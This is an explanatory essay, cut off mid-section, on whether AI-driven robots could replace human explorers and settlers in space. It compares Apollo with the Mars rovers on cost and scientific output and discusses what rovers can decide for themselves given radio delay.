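# Whether advanced AI could make human space settlement unnecessary

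## What the question asks and what settlement is for

Some scientists and futurists argue that machines run by artificial intelligence (AI) will soon explore, build and work beyond Earth better than people can, so nobody will need to go. The argument concerns both crewed exploration, in which people travel, work and return, and space settlement. A settlement is a lasting community beyond Earth whose members live and raise children there, and nobody has founded one yet.

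*Lets Send AI Astronauts, Not Humans, to the Moon*, by the astrophysicist Avi Loeb (2026), states the claim most plainly, in its title. Loeb wrote it that April, when a flight around the Moon had just inspired many children to want to go there. He thought adults should warn them that the lunar surface would be worse for them than breathing asbestos.

The four astronauts of Artemis II left Florida on 1 April and came down in the Pacific on 10 April. They travelled as far as 252,756 miles from Earth, farther than anyone before them, on the first crewed trip to the Moon in more than half a century (NASA, 2026). NASA now plans to land a crew near the lunar south pole in 2028 and build a base.

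AI programs have begun to do long technical jobs alone. METR, a non-profit that tests them, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. On METR's original chart, the time horizon of leading models doubled every four months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new version adds far longer tasks and shows some abilities still growing exponentially. The models did worse where success is hard to check. For example, METR's staff asked them to design new tests for AI and judged none of the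 designs useful. All of this work was done on computers, so it bears on the planning and deciding that astronauts do, but hardly at all on their manual work.

### Three claims that people run together

"Machines can replace us in space" can mean at least three things, and a person can consistently accept one and reject the others.

The mildest claim, the explorer claim, is that a machine crew (robots and software that do the astronauts' work for human purposes) could replace a human crew. Evidence about performance, cost and risk can settle this, though perhaps only for one destination and one decade at a time. Much depends on autonomy, a machine's ability to choose and carry out actions without waiting for instructions, because a radio signal takes minutes to reach Mars.

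The settler claim goes further and is that machines could replace the people who would have lived beyond Earth. The engineering version is that robots could mine materials and build and repair an outpost with nobody aboard. The stronger version is that nothing would be lost by leaving people out. By the definition above, an outpost with only robots is not a settlement, however large it grows. Anyone who holds the stronger version must therefore believe that settlers were wanted only for their labour.

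The successor claim concerns humanity as a whole. A machine successor is an artificial agent that takes humanity's place in space and pursues its own life or aims there. Successionism is the view that this replacement would be acceptable or good. Successful rover missions could not show that this view is right, because the dispute is about what deserves to continue.

Evidence for the explorer claim can also count in favour of human settlement. Robots that could build a habitat and keep its air clean would remove one of the main obstacles to living in it. Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) says of interstellar exploration that "silicon astronauts" may well be first into any new terrain, and that their discoveries may later help people to follow. Daniel Britt, a planetary scientist interviewed for FARSIGHT's *Farewell to the Astronaut?*, sees two ways for robotics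 to develop. Robots might acquire something like human insight, or they might supply the protection and sustenance that would let people travel beyond Mars.

Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, judged each of the three claims differently in a speech in May 2024. In *The Future of Spaceflight*, he expects AI to close the gap between robotic and human explorers within 10 or 20 years, and he opposes spending public money on sending people to Mars. He also thinks privately funded thrill-seekers will perhaps have a base there by 2100, but that mass emigration will never happen. Because the settlers would be ill-adapted to Mars and beyond the reach of regulators, he expects them to redesign their own bodies and their children's. Some of their descendants might eventually become wholly inorganic minds in deep space, so these machine successors would depend on humans having settled space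 first.

### A short history of the idea

The idea that machinery might make space settlement unnecessary is nearly as old as serious thought about settlement. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the British physicist J. D. Bernal imagined hollow globes about ten miles across, built mostly from asteroids or other planetary debris, each housing twenty or thirty thousand people. He also imagined surgeons and engineers mechanising the human body, and he thought the two projects "obviously complementary". But he wrote that space suits a mechanised being better than an organic one, and that a being that had shed most of its body, along with its need for oxygen and food, could do without the enclosed globes. His argument implies that the colonies would be a temporary stage. Bernal described the outcome as a transformation of humanity more than a fulfilment of it, and gave the scheme about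 an even chance.

Later writers took up different parts of this. Clynes and Kline (1960), in *Cyborgs and Space*, proposed the "cyborg", an astronaut whose drugs and implanted devices would regulate the body automatically, leaving the person free to explore. A cyborg is a hybrid, meaning a person changed by implants, drugs, gene editing or partial replacement of the body in order to live in space. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec did away with the human body altogether, describing intelligent machines as humanity's heirs, or "mind children". In the debate over space exploration, advocates of robots and advocates of crews observed for a couple of decades what The Space Review calls a truce, with robots as scouts and assistants for the people who would follow. Donald Goldsmith and Martin Rees ended the truce in 2022 with *The End of Astronauts*, which argues for leaving exploration to machines.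 Their thesis is more modest than Bernal's or Moravec's because it concerns only explorers, not humanity as a whole.

### Five purposes and a test

Shortly before Artemis II flew, The Space Review carried an article asking what the people who put billions into human spaceflight are trying to accomplish. Attempts to answer that question overlap but differ. The Air and Space Academy's *Philosophy and human motivations for space exploration* (2023) distinguishes exploration, which aims at discovery, from exploitation, which has a lasting economic goal, and both from colonisation. *What do we need to ask before settling space?* (Schwartz, Wells-Jensen and colleagues, 2021) discusses five reasons for settlement: long-term survival, resources, scientific knowledge, adventure and spiritual insight. Adventure and spiritual insight are both experiences of the people who go, so they fit under the broader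 purpose of people living in space. Neither list includes the wish to see intelligence spread through the universe, which motivates much of the writing on machine successors. Adding it gives five purposes: survival, resources, scientific knowledge, people living in space and the spread of intelligence. National prestige is a related political motive.

One way to sort the purposes of settlement is to ask whether anything would still be missing if a machine did the job perfectly with nobody aboard. If nothing would be missing, people were a means to the purpose, and a better tool can replace them. Otherwise, people are part of the purpose itself, and tools can help them but not replace them.

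| Purpose | What success would be | Where people come in |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge | Data and samples for researchers to study | A means |
| Resources and industry | Materials, energy or goods that someone will buy | A means, except in tourism |
| Survival of the species | Living people after a catastrophe on Earth | Part of the end, though the colony is a means |
| Spread of intelligence | Thinking minds across more of the universe | A means, unless the minds must be human |
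| People living there | Human lives and communities beyond Earth | The end itself |
| National prestige | The regard of other countries and of voters | A means, for as long as audiences prize crews |

A committee of the US National Academies came close to applying the same test in 2014, when it reviewed every argument it had heard for human spaceflight. It classed economic benefits, security, national standing, education and science as pragmatic rationales, and the survival of the species and a shared destiny to explore as aspirational ones. The committee judged that the pragmatic rationales had never seemed adequate by themselves, perhaps because robots and other programmes can deliver the same benefits.

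*Taking Aristotle to the Moon and Beyond* (Faith, 2024) draws a related distinction between "telic" efforts, which aim at a definite end point, and "atelic" ones, which have no end point and may be worth doing for their own sake. Machines cannot take over every telic effort, because some, such as putting the first person on Mars, require a person.

**Scientific knowledge** is the clearest example of a goal for which sending people is a means. A rock is the same whether a robot or a person brings it back, and scientists study it on Earth either way. Whether to send a geologist therefore depends on what geologists and robots can each do for the money. In 2014 the National Academies' committee found that robots could go farther, sooner and far more cheaply, but could not match people's flexibility. It called the balance "constantly shifting" and said that this might change. Some research does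 study the human body itself. Artemis II, for example, carried an experiment on how human tissue responds to weightlessness and deep-space radiation. But that knowledge is a poor reason for deciding to go, because it is most useful to people who have already decided.

Much the same holds for **resources and industry**. Bernal pointed out that the Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's energy. If a civilisation wanted more, it would matter little whether people or machines tended the collectors. Rees expects robotic fabricators to assemble giant structures in orbit, such as telescope mirrors too large and thin to launch whole. The National Academies' committee doubted that any defensible calculation would ever show a positive economic return on human spaceflight, which is a reason not to send human miners but doesn't rule out robotic mining. Tourism is the exception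 because it requires human passengers.

**Survival of the species** requires living people by definition. A reserve settlement is a self-sufficient colony meant to keep humanity alive if everyone on Earth dies, so one that housed only robots would not serve this purpose. A better tool might still replace the colony, since anything that made extinction on Earth less likely would serve the same purpose, possibly sooner and for more people. It is also uncertain whether a colony would work; the National Academies' committee considered it impossible to say whether settlements could ever outlive the human presence on Earth. If "humanity" includes human culture or artificial descendants, a machine tending an archive might count as a kind of survival, but that definition changes the purpose and anyone who adopts it needs to justify the change.

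The case for sending machines instead of people is strongest when the goal is the **spread of intelligence**. If what matters is that thinking minds exist in more places, sending bodies that need air and water is an expensive way to achieve it. Some arguments for human settlement also rest on this goal. In 1997 the cosmochemist John Lewis suggested that off-world settlements would allow the population to grow and so produce more geniuses, an argument that FARSIGHT takes from Goldsmith and Rees's book. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, would supply that talent without settlers and so remove Lewis's reason for sending them. Someone who cares specifically about human minds, or who doubts that machines have experiences at all, will not accept the substitution, and better engineering will not resolve a disagreement about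 which minds count.

The remaining purpose of settlement is to have **people living in space**. Bernal expected his globes to be inhabited first by space navigators, then by scientists who could make their observations better away from Earth, and finally by "those who for any reason were dissatisfied with earthly conditions". Machines could take over the work of the navigators and scientists, but they could only build homes for the dissatisfied. Rees concedes this when he compares his Martian volunteers to mountaineers, for whom a photograph from the summit is no substitute for the climb.

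Joshua Colwell, a physicist who also spoke to FARSIGHT, is not persuaded by this sort of reason. He says that seeing a place in person may well differ from looking at a probe's picture, but nearly everyone will only see pictures anyway. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants the public to pay for a few astronauts' experiences, but it is weaker against settlers, who would be going for their own sake. Schwartz and colleagues raise a deeper problem, which is that every rationale for settlement, including adventure and spiritual insight, brings ethical questions. Settling space for the sake of people could still be a bad idea, for instance because children born in a colony would not have chosen to live there.

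The planetary scientist Ian Crawford argues that a good society is at peace but still has an open future, so that its members are more than caretakers of past achievements, and that an ambitious programme of human space exploration would keep the future open. The philosopher John Danaher reconstructs this argument in *The intellectual case for manned space* (2018). In it, the people who benefit are mostly those who stay at home, and the astronauts are a means of keeping them vigorous. But robotic exploration would also bring new discoveries and give engineers hard problems to solve. Crawford therefore needs the further premise that a society gains something from sending its own members that it could not gain from sending robots. That premise may be true, but the argument as Danaher sets it out depends heavily on it.

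**National prestige** gives governments a reason to send people into space as long as crews impress the public more than probes do, as they do now. Rees and Goldsmith, in *The end of astronauts*, add that astronauts on another world can imply that their country has ownership rights there, although the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory. But prestige is a weak basis for anything permanent. Gangale (2026), in *Apollo, Artemis, and beyond*, recalls that NASA's appropriations peaked in fiscal year 1966, three years before anyone walked on the Moon, and that Congress was unwilling to fund Saturn V rockets beyond the first fifteen. Rivalry paid for visits to the Moon, but a town on Mars would need either support for generations or an income of its own.

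### Refuting one purpose and dismissing them all

The most common mistake in this debate is to treat an argument against one of these purposes as an argument against all of them. It usually begins with the argument that robots can study Mars more cheaply, so there is no good case for sending people, and AI has therefore made settlement unnecessary. The last step holds only if science was the purpose of settlement. Loeb's asbestos comparison has the same limit. It is a strong objection to a child's holiday on the Moon, and it gives settlers reason to want better seals and filters, but it has no bearing on whether humanity needs a reserve or whether dissatisfied people may leave. Goldsmith and Rees recognize the problem in the opening of their book, quoted in Physics World, where they ask whether comparing robots' abilities with people's might "miss a more important issue", that of inspiration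 and of humanity's destiny.

Defenders of astronauts make the same mistake in reverse. FARSIGHT introduces its article by claiming that crewed missions will always be necessary, whatever happens in robotics and AI. But much of its evidence is that present-day rovers are slow, which progress in robotics and AI would change.

The reasons people give in public for going to space are often not the ones that move them. Michael Griffin (2007), in *Space Exploration*, a speech he gave while head of NASA, contrasted "real" reasons with "acceptable" ones. His real reasons included curiosity, rivalry and the wish to leave monuments. The summary accompanying Planetary Radio's *Real and Acceptable Reasons for Space Exploration* (2024) describes the acceptable ones as logical and policy-friendly, such as workforce development and technology spin-offs. Stahl (2025), in *Why send people back to the Moon?*,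 remembers asking the question while training as an astrophysicist. The answers ranged from "because it's cool" to the survival of humanity, and "for science" was the rarest. Critics who refute the scientific case may therefore be refuting an argument that few enthusiasts relied on. Official language does not help critics tell the arguments apart. NASA's announcement of Artemis II's return groups several reasons together as though they were one, listing scientific discovery, economic benefits, an enduring human presence on the Moon and preparation for Mars in a single sentence.

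The purposes of settlement do support one another when somebody has to pay for it. The National Academies' committee found that no single rationale justified the cost and risk of human spaceflight, but it recommended continuing because the aspirational reasons and practical benefits together did. If machines come to deliver the practical benefits alone, that combined case weakens, and a taxpayer with no particular wish to see people on Mars loses a reason to fund human missions. Rees accepts this argument against public funding, but he would leave human voyages beyond low Earth orbit to private sponsors and willing volunteers, and he thinks the rest of us should cheer them on.

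## Comparing people and robots as explorers

Goldsmith and Rees argue that robots are already better than astronauts at gathering knowledge and that their lead will grow as AI improves. A decade before their book, Ian Crawford argued that an astronaut gets so much more done in a day than a rover that the higher cost of sending people can be justified. Most of the figures on each side are sound. Whether they favour robots or astronauts depends largely on whether the science budget has to cover the flight.

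### The case for sending only robots

A crew needs a continuous supply of oxygen, water, food and shelter, whereas a probe needs only power. Goldsmith and Rees's *Do We Really Need to Send Humans into Space?* (Scientific American, 2020) says that Opportunity, a rover that spent more than 15 years on Mars, almost certainly cost less than 1 per cent of what a comparable human expedition would. Their later book gives a general cost ratio of 50 to 1, according to Beichman's *More machine than human?* (2023), a favourable review by an astronomer who works at the NASA laboratory that builds the rovers and discloses that Goldsmith is an old friend. Goldsmith and Rees also judge that the International Space Station has returned far less for its cost than robotic missions have.

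Rees writes in The Conversation's *Artemis: why it may be the last mission for NASA astronauts* that each launch of NASA's Artemis rocket costs an estimated $2 billion to $4 billion, and that a crewed round trip to Mars could cost the agency $1 trillion. By comparison, The Hustle's *Will astronauts become obsolete?* puts the entire mission of Perseverance, the rover NASA landed on Mars in 2021, at about $2.75 billion.

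Human spaceflight is expensive partly because it is dangerous. According to Scientific American, about 3 per cent of the astronauts who have set out for space have not survived. Two of the space shuttle's 135 flights ended in disaster, a failure rate of under 2 per cent, and each disaster killed seven people. NASA responded by adopting a culture of safety, which Rees blames for the high price of a Mars mission. He thinks it unrealistic to expect a failure rate as low as the shuttle's on a two-year journey. When a robotic probe fails, its owners lose money and scientific results, but there is no crew to lose.

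Goldsmith and Rees also expect robots to keep improving relative to human explorers, because engineers improve machines every year while human bodies stay the same. They concede that in 1972 no machine could have matched the first geologist on the Moon, who noticed orange soil that was probably volcanic, but they say robots could already outperform astronauts by the time of their book.

The weakest part of their case is the forecast that AI will close the remaining gap. The book draws on a list of 18 skills useful to an explorer, in which people beat robots at 13 and tie with them at one. It predicts that in 20 or 30 years people will lead only, or almost only, in cognition and decision-making. A reviewer in The Space Review objected that the book gave no grounds for this prediction and that general-purpose AI had lagged behind forecasts for decades. Software has since advanced fast enough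 to weaken the second objection, but several of the 18 skills, such as agility and dexterity, also depend on hardware.

The scores are also older than the 2012 date Goldsmith and Rees give. Crawford published them that year, but he had taken them from a survey of several dozen planetary scientists and engineers that James Garvin of NASA reported in 2004. Crawford noted that the Mars rovers' long lives had since shifted the endurance entry towards robots. Garvin listed an objective measure for only nine of the skills, so the other half of the scorecard is professional opinion.

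Chris McKay, an astrobiologist who has helped to plan NASA's Mars missions, gave a slower forecast when Goldsmith and Rees interviewed him in 2021. He said that robots' abilities would need to double at least five times to match those of a capable human field assistant. Physics World's *Human versus machine, in space* (2022) reports that each doubling was then taking more than a decade. At that pace, five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, would take more than 50 years, though McKay thought that innovation in the space business might greatly shorten the wait. He saw no robotic equivalent of a field scientist on the horizon.

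The book also contains mistakes about prices. One chapter gives SpaceX's price for delivering cargo to the space station as $1,250 a pound, and a later one gives it as $8,000. The Space Review points out that NASA's Inspector General estimated about $28,700 a pound under the original contracts in 2018, and suggests that the authors may have counted the weight of the spacecraft as cargo. The correction helps their argument, because if supplies cost between 4 and 23 times what they wrote, keeping people in space is even more expensive than they supposed.

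### Crawford's evidence from the field

*Dispelling the myth of robotic efficiency* (Crawford, 2012) bases its comparison of people and robots as explorers of other worlds mainly on evidence from Apollo. The crew of Apollo 17 drove 35.7 kilometres in three days in December 1972, while the Mars rover Opportunity took eight years, from January 2004 to December 2011, to cover 34.4 kilometres. The astronauts averaged nearly 12 kilometres a day, about 1,000 times the rover's average of 12 metres.

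Astronauts also brought back far more samples than robots did. Apollo's six landings returned 382 kilograms of rock and soil from more than 2,000 spots on the Moon. Three Soviet robots, Luna 16, 20 and 24, returned 0.32 kilograms from three spots. No robot had returned anything from Mars.

Distance and weight are crude measures, so Crawford also cites Steve Squyres, who had good reason to favour rovers as the chief scientist for Spirit and Opportunity. Squyres wrote in 2005 that a person could do in less than a minute most of what those rovers could do in a perfect Martian day. Taken literally, that makes a person about 1,500 times as fast, though Crawford calls the estimate off-the-cuff.

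He also describes a field test at Haughton, an impact crater in the Canadian Arctic. Kelly Snook and colleagues, who reported the test in 2007, had a rover and a person in a spacesuit do the same kinds of exploration task. Operators in California teleoperated the rover, steering it remotely in real time or nearly so. The rover was more sophisticated than those then in space, and the researchers simulated AI abilities that they did not expect on real missions before 2015. They concluded that people could be 10 to 100 times as productive per unit of time as future robots controlled from Earth.

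Crawford explains that this is lower than Squyres's figure because a robot under live control gets more done than one like Opportunity, which worked through instructions with little supervision. However, the radio delay rules out live control from Earth beyond the Moon. His explanation is reasonable, but the rover at Haughton represented the AI of about 2015 as researchers imagined it in 2007, so the test doesn't show how a person would compare with a rover designed now.

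Crawford's last measure is the number of refereed scientific papers per day on the surface. The Apollo astronauts spent a total of 12.5 days on the Moon, including time spent eating and sleeping in the lander. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity had spent a combined 5,162 days on Mars by the end of 2011. By this measure, Apollo was more than 1,000 times as productive as the rovers.

He takes the closeness of this result to Squyres's estimate as support for both, but they measure different things. Squyres was describing a minute of active work, and the astronauts were outside their landers for only 3.4 of the 12.5 days. At 1,500 times a rover's pace, 3.4 days of work equals 5,100 rover-days, almost exactly the total the two rovers had already worked. By Squyres's estimate, then, all the Apollo missions together did about as much fieldwork as Spirit and Opportunity had by then.

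### Who pays for the flight

Crawford concludes that missions like Apollo are roughly 100 to 1,000 times as efficient as robots but cost only 10 to 100 times as much. Apollo cost about $175 billion in 2011 money, 70 times as much as Curiosity, the large rover that was on its way to Mars when he wrote. Apollo visited six sites and Curiosity would visit one, so he estimates that Apollo cost 12 times as much per site.

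This comparison is flawed because it measures efficiency per day but cost per mission. A rover that does little each day can still do a lot for its price if it works for years. To know how much work a mission did for its cost, we have to multiply the daily rate by the number of days.

If one day of Apollo produced as much science as 1,000 days of a rover, Apollo's 12.5 days were worth 12,500 rover-days, about 2.4 times the 5,162 days of the Mars Exploration Rovers. The two rovers cost $0.98 billion in 2011 dollars, and Apollo cost about 178 times as much. On that assumption, each dollar spent on the rovers bought about 74 times as much science as a dollar spent on Apollo.

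Crawford also compares the costs by counting only what science added to Apollo's, because rivalry was the reason for the program and the United States would have spent nearly all the money even if the astronauts had done no science. The added spending went on instruments, geological training, a laboratory for the samples, grants to researchers and the lunar car. He puts this at $387 million in 1972 dollars, or $2.09 billion in 2011 dollars, which is 1.2 per cent of Apollo's total cost. The added spending is only 2.1 times what the rovers cost, and on this basis Apollo comes out slightly ahead of them.

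| What science pays for | Apollo's cost compared with the two rovers' | Apollo's output per dollar compared with theirs | Daily advantage at which they would tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole programme | 178 times | about 1/74 | about 74,000 to 1 |
| Only what science added | 2.1 times | about 1.1 times | about 880 to 1 |

Two of the inputs are biased against Apollo. Crawford's result was "over" three orders of magnitude, so 1,000 is a lower bound, and his price for the rovers includes only their first 90 days of operations, although they worked for years. Only an enormous error in either input would change the answer in the first row. At 1,000 to 1, the rovers would have had to cost about $72 billion for Apollo, at full price, to match them.

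The result in the second row is much less certain. If the later years of operations raised the rovers' cost by half, Apollo's lead per dollar would grow from a factor of about 1.1 to 1.7. If we instead use Squyres's estimate and count only the hours that astronauts spent outside, the rovers win by about two to one. A rover twice as productive as Opportunity at the same price would also win by about that much, and McKay described a much larger improvement than that. Progress in AI weakens Crawford's case most on this measure, although better software would also make astronauts more productive, and recent rovers have cost far more than Opportunity did.

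Crawford's conclusion is therefore easier to reconcile with Goldsmith and Rees's than it seems. Crawford is advising scientists, who he says will get more for their money by "piggy-backing" on flights that governments pay for anyway, while Rees is advising taxpayers on whether to pay for those flights. Scientists who are offered space for instruments on a spacecraft already going to the Moon should usually accept, but the offer doesn't give anyone else a reason to launch it. The private expeditions Rees prefers would also suit Crawford's scientists if the billionaires funding them allowed scientists aboard.

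The people who pay for a crewed mission choose where it goes and how long it stays, and the science has to fit their plans. In a 2022 survey of priorities in planetary science, the National Academies warned that scientific requirements were not driving the capabilities of Artemis, The Space Review reported, and called it imperative that the programme support breakthrough science. Crawford's accounting also assumes that the money for crews would not otherwise have gone to robots. That was a safe assumption during the Moon race, but it is less safe when crewed and robotic missions compete for one agency's budget.

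### Whether papers are a fair measure

With Crawford's figure of 1,000, the sum above compares total numbers of papers rather than how fast astronauts work, because he got that figure by dividing papers by days and the sum multiplies by days again. The result shows only that Apollo had led to at least 2.4 times as many papers as the two rovers by 2011. Apollo had also had some 40 years to accumulate papers, against eight for the rovers. Crawford answers that papers from Apollo were still appearing at a rising rate, at least as fast as those from the rovers, so he expected no robotic mission ever to catch up.

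Another defect of papers per day as a measure is that it penalizes long missions. Opportunity might well have scored higher if it had broken down after its first three productive months. Its operators kept it going because another day on Mars cost little and might turn up something new, but an average doesn't show the value of continuing.

Counting papers has the advantage that nobody designed the measure to favor astronauts. Crawford searched a standard astronomical database for refereed papers and checked that the Apollo papers were about the missions. He thinks he missed some, since geologists often publish in journals the database does not cover. But a count gives a minor reanalysis of a Moon rock the same weight as the discovery that water once flowed at a landing site. It also reflects how many laboratories had funding and material to study.

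The number of papers a mission produces may depend mostly on the samples it brings back. In Crawford's comparison, the most productive missions after Apollo were the three robotic Luna missions, which together returned less than half a kilogram of material. Crawford himself concludes that samples generate papers, and argues that crews will always bring back more of them because they have to come home anyway. However, his chart of papers per day leaves out the Lunas because he says they could not move about and so did no fieldwork. Each spent only about a day on the Moon, so on that chart they might have rivalled the astronauts. Crawford's evidence is most convincing on the value of getting rocks into laboratories on Earth, but whether people need to collect them is a separate question.

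### Samples since 2012

China has since narrowed the gap with two robots. Chang'e-5 returned 1.73 kilograms from the near side of the Moon in December 2020, and Chang'e-6 returned 1.94 kilograms in June 2024, the first samples from the far side. Including the Luna samples, robots have now brought back about 4 kilograms. Apollo brought back about 96 times that weight, compared with about 1,200 times the Luna total.

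Apollo's samples are still far more varied, with 2,000 collecting spots against five robotic landing sites. But the Chinese missions went to places that scientists particularly wanted to sample, and scientists learned things that more rock from the Apollo sites could not have shown them. The lava from Chang'e-5 was about two billion years old, roughly a billion years younger than the youngest lavas dated from the Apollo collection. Chang'e-6 brought back samples from the far side, where no crew has yet landed.

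Robots could also collect rocks for astronauts to carry home. The 2022 survey endorsed Endurance-A, a proposed rover that would drive more than 1,000 kilometres across a giant basin on the Moon and gather 100 kilograms of samples, which astronauts would bring back in an Artemis lander. An average Apollo landing returned about 64 kilograms, so the rover would collect more than an average Apollo crew did, and the astronauts' main contribution would be a spacecraft that returns to Earth.

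Returning samples from Mars has proved harder than collecting them. Perseverance has collected more than 30, including one that NASA described as "the clearest sign of life" yet found there, according to Live Science's *NASA's Mars Sample Return is dead*. Semafor's *NASA won't bring back Mars sample* (2026) reports that the mission to fetch them was expected to cost $11 billion and finish around 2040. The Planetary Society's *Save NASA Science 2025* (2026) records that lawmakers wrote in January 2026 that their spending agreement did not support the existing programme, and that the president signed the bill on 23 January. Space Odyssey Hub's *Mars Sample Return* reports that the European Space Agency, NASA's partner, abandoned the project that March, and that China's Tianwen-3 is on course to bring back the first samples.

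Crawford anticipated this when he warned that robotic missions were getting more expensive, from $374 million for a small rover in 1997 to $2.5 billion for Curiosity, and would become unaffordable for science budgets. At the time, returning samples from Mars was estimated to cost $6.5 billion. Perseverance cost little more than Curiosity even before adjusting for inflation, so rover costs have not risen as he expected, but the cost of sample return has.

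This doesn't mean that astronauts should fetch the tubes. NASA's entire science directorate received $7.25 billion for 2026, according to the Space.com columnist Leonard David, and a Congress that would not spend $11 billion over many years on Martian rocks would be unlikely to spend a trillion on them. A crew might still cost less per kilogram. Studies of robotic sample return have generally assumed no more than half a kilogram, which at $11 billion is $22 billion a kilogram. A trillion-dollar crewed mission would cost less per kilogram if it brought back 46 kilograms, which is less than an average Apollo landing did. But the first half-kilogram from Mars would probably teach scientists far more than the forty-sixth kilogram, and the record of the Luna missions suggests that laboratories can learn a lot from small samples.

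### The science planned for crews on Mars

The National Academies' *A Science Strategy for the Human Exploration of Mars* (2026) is the most detailed recent account of what people might do on Mars. It ranks 11 objectives, with the search for past or present life first. Its preferred plan is a crewed landing of 30 Martian days, followed by a cargo delivery and then a crewed stay of 300 Martian days at the same site.

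NASA paid for the study and, as SpacePolicyOnline's *Human Exploration of Mars Gets a Science Strategy* explains, asked the committee to choose science for human explorers given the existing focus on sending them. The committee assumed that engineers would solve the problems of landing, life support and the return journey, and it did not compare the cost of a crew with that of robots. This plan and the list of objectives therefore do not show that astronauts would be a better choice than robots.

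Only four of the objectives are about Mars itself: life, the cycles of water and carbon dioxide, geology, and dust storms. The other seven are mostly about living there, including the crew's health, the microbes in their habitat, the effect of dust on their bodies and equipment, and whether plants and animals can reproduce over several generations. Like the tissue experiment on Artemis II, most of this work would mainly help people who had already decided to go.

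The committee argues for people on the first four because they can change course quickly. An astronaut surveys a site, forms a hypothesis, takes a measurement and uses the result to decide what to do next. The National Academies say that robots have "not yet fully replicated" this adaptability, but they expect this gap to change. The preface leaves open how far AI and robots might carry out a given measurement in future. *Search for Life Should Be Top Science Priority for First Human Landing* (Lowry, 2025) reports that the committee wants NASA to hold a recurring summit on how people, robots and AI should work together.

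One of the campaigns would drill towards liquid water beneath the frozen crust, where Martian microbes might survive. Crawford lists deep drilling among the jobs that robots are unlikely to manage. If he is right, robots probably couldn't reach the water, so their speed and cost relative to people wouldn't matter for that job. But the committee did not specify how the drilling would work, and no mission, crewed or robotic, has yet drilled that deep on another world.

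Long stays would also make crews better value for money, because much of the cost is in the journey. If people on Mars matched Crawford's figure for Apollo, 300 Martian days of their work would be worth about 308,000 days of a Mars Exploration Rover's. The two rovers supplied about 5,300 days for each billion dollars. That is 17 times as much per dollar as the crew would supply at Rees's price of a trillion dollars, and about three times as much as it would supply at Apollo's price. At $59 billion, the crew would match the rovers. Crawford cites plans for Mars missions that cost about as much as Apollo or less. This rough calculation mixes the dollars of different years. It also assumes that a crew's three-hundredth day at one site would be as productive as its first, which is probably too generous, because Apollo's record came from short visits to six sites.

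No such calculation accounts for contamination, which matters most for the committee's first objective. People carry microbes that sterilisation cannot fully remove. Goldsmith and Rees point out that if explorers found Earth-like organisms on Mars, they might be unable to tell whether the organisms had arrived recently or eons before. The committee recommends that NASA keep working to revise planetary protection rules, which it describes as "currently limiting", and that it bring samples home from every crewed mission. Crawford, though confident in astronauts, thought that robots would have to return samples before people could responsibly go to Mars. With the American mission cancelled, meeting that condition now depends largely on Tianwen-3.

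## Testing what machines can decide for themselves

The National Academies want people on Mars partly because a person can look at a result and change the plan on the spot. A robot can do that only if it can decide without asking Earth. Radio signals already travel at the speed of light, so better equipment will never shorten the wait for an answer. The last column below gives the maximum number of decisions that someone on Earth could approve for a machine in a day, if they answered every request instantly.

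| Destination | Distance from Earth | Signal there and back | Most approvals in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 384,000 km | 2.6 seconds | about 34,000 |
| Mars at its closest | 55 million km | 6 minutes | about 235 |
| Mars on average | 225 million km | 25 minutes | 57 |
| Mars at its farthest | 400 million km | 44 minutes | 32 |
| Saturn | 1.2 to 1.65 billion km | 2.2 to 3.1 hours | 7 to 10 |

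A real Mars rover would get far fewer. In December 2025 Mars was 362 million kilometres away, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, so a request and its answer took 40 minutes. A rover that worked eight hours a day and needed approval for every step could have taken 12 steps a day, or eight if controllers had spent 20 minutes looking at the pictures before each reply.

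In practice the number is closer to one. Rovers send most of their data through orbiters that pass overhead only a few times a day. Stahl (2025) writes in *Exploration on autopilot* that experts plan detailed schedules for the rovers almost daily, and each rover has to carry out its schedule before anyone sees the result. On 10 December, for example, Perseverance drove 246 metres in two and a half hours. If controllers had had to approve every ten metres, the signals alone would have taken almost 17 hours.

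Some decisions can't wait even a minute for instructions from Earth. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft deliberately hit an asteroid about 160 metres wide, 11 million kilometres from Earth, at about 6 kilometres a second. DART travelled more than 400 kilometres in the time a signal took to reach Earth and return, so an onboard program commanded the spacecraft for the whole final phase.

Distance also limits how much a probe can report. According to Stahl, one instrument on a lander on Jupiter's moon Europa might collect 40 times as much data in a minute as the lander could transmit in its lifetime. Software will have to choose what to send. Europe's Rosalind Franklin rover will use AI in its search for organic compounds on Mars, and NASA's Dragonfly will use similar technology on Saturn's moon Titan. Both are due to launch in 2028. Discarding an important measurement is a worse mistake than sending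 a dull one, which only wastes some transmission time, because scientists may never find out what they lost.

Speed and staff costs are better reasons for autonomy on the Moon than signal delay, because the Moon is close enough for people on Earth to steer a robot there. Stahl describes a version of the Endurance rover that would rely on onboard intelligence to cover up to 2,000 kilometres in three years, more than 50 times Perseverance's pace. NASA's science directorate spent $2.4 billion on running its missions during the 2010s, and Stahl calculates that saving 15 per cent of that would have paid for DART.

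### What a rover does alone

People on Earth plan each day's drive for a Mars rover. They study pictures from orbit and from the rover, then mark out a route as a string of waypoints, which are fixed spots where the rover takes up new instructions. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) runs the rovers for NASA. Its *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that drivers usually place waypoints no more than 100 metres apart to avoid hazards, and that people had planned rover routes for 28 years.

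Perseverance steers itself between waypoints. Its steering program, AutoNav, builds a height map from photos of the ground ahead, compares several possible paths and follows one. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the options from one drive, which the human drivers use to understand why the rover chose one path over another. AutoNav works only from the rover's own viewpoint and can't plan far ahead, so it can avoid a boulder but might not detect that the way round leads to a dead end.

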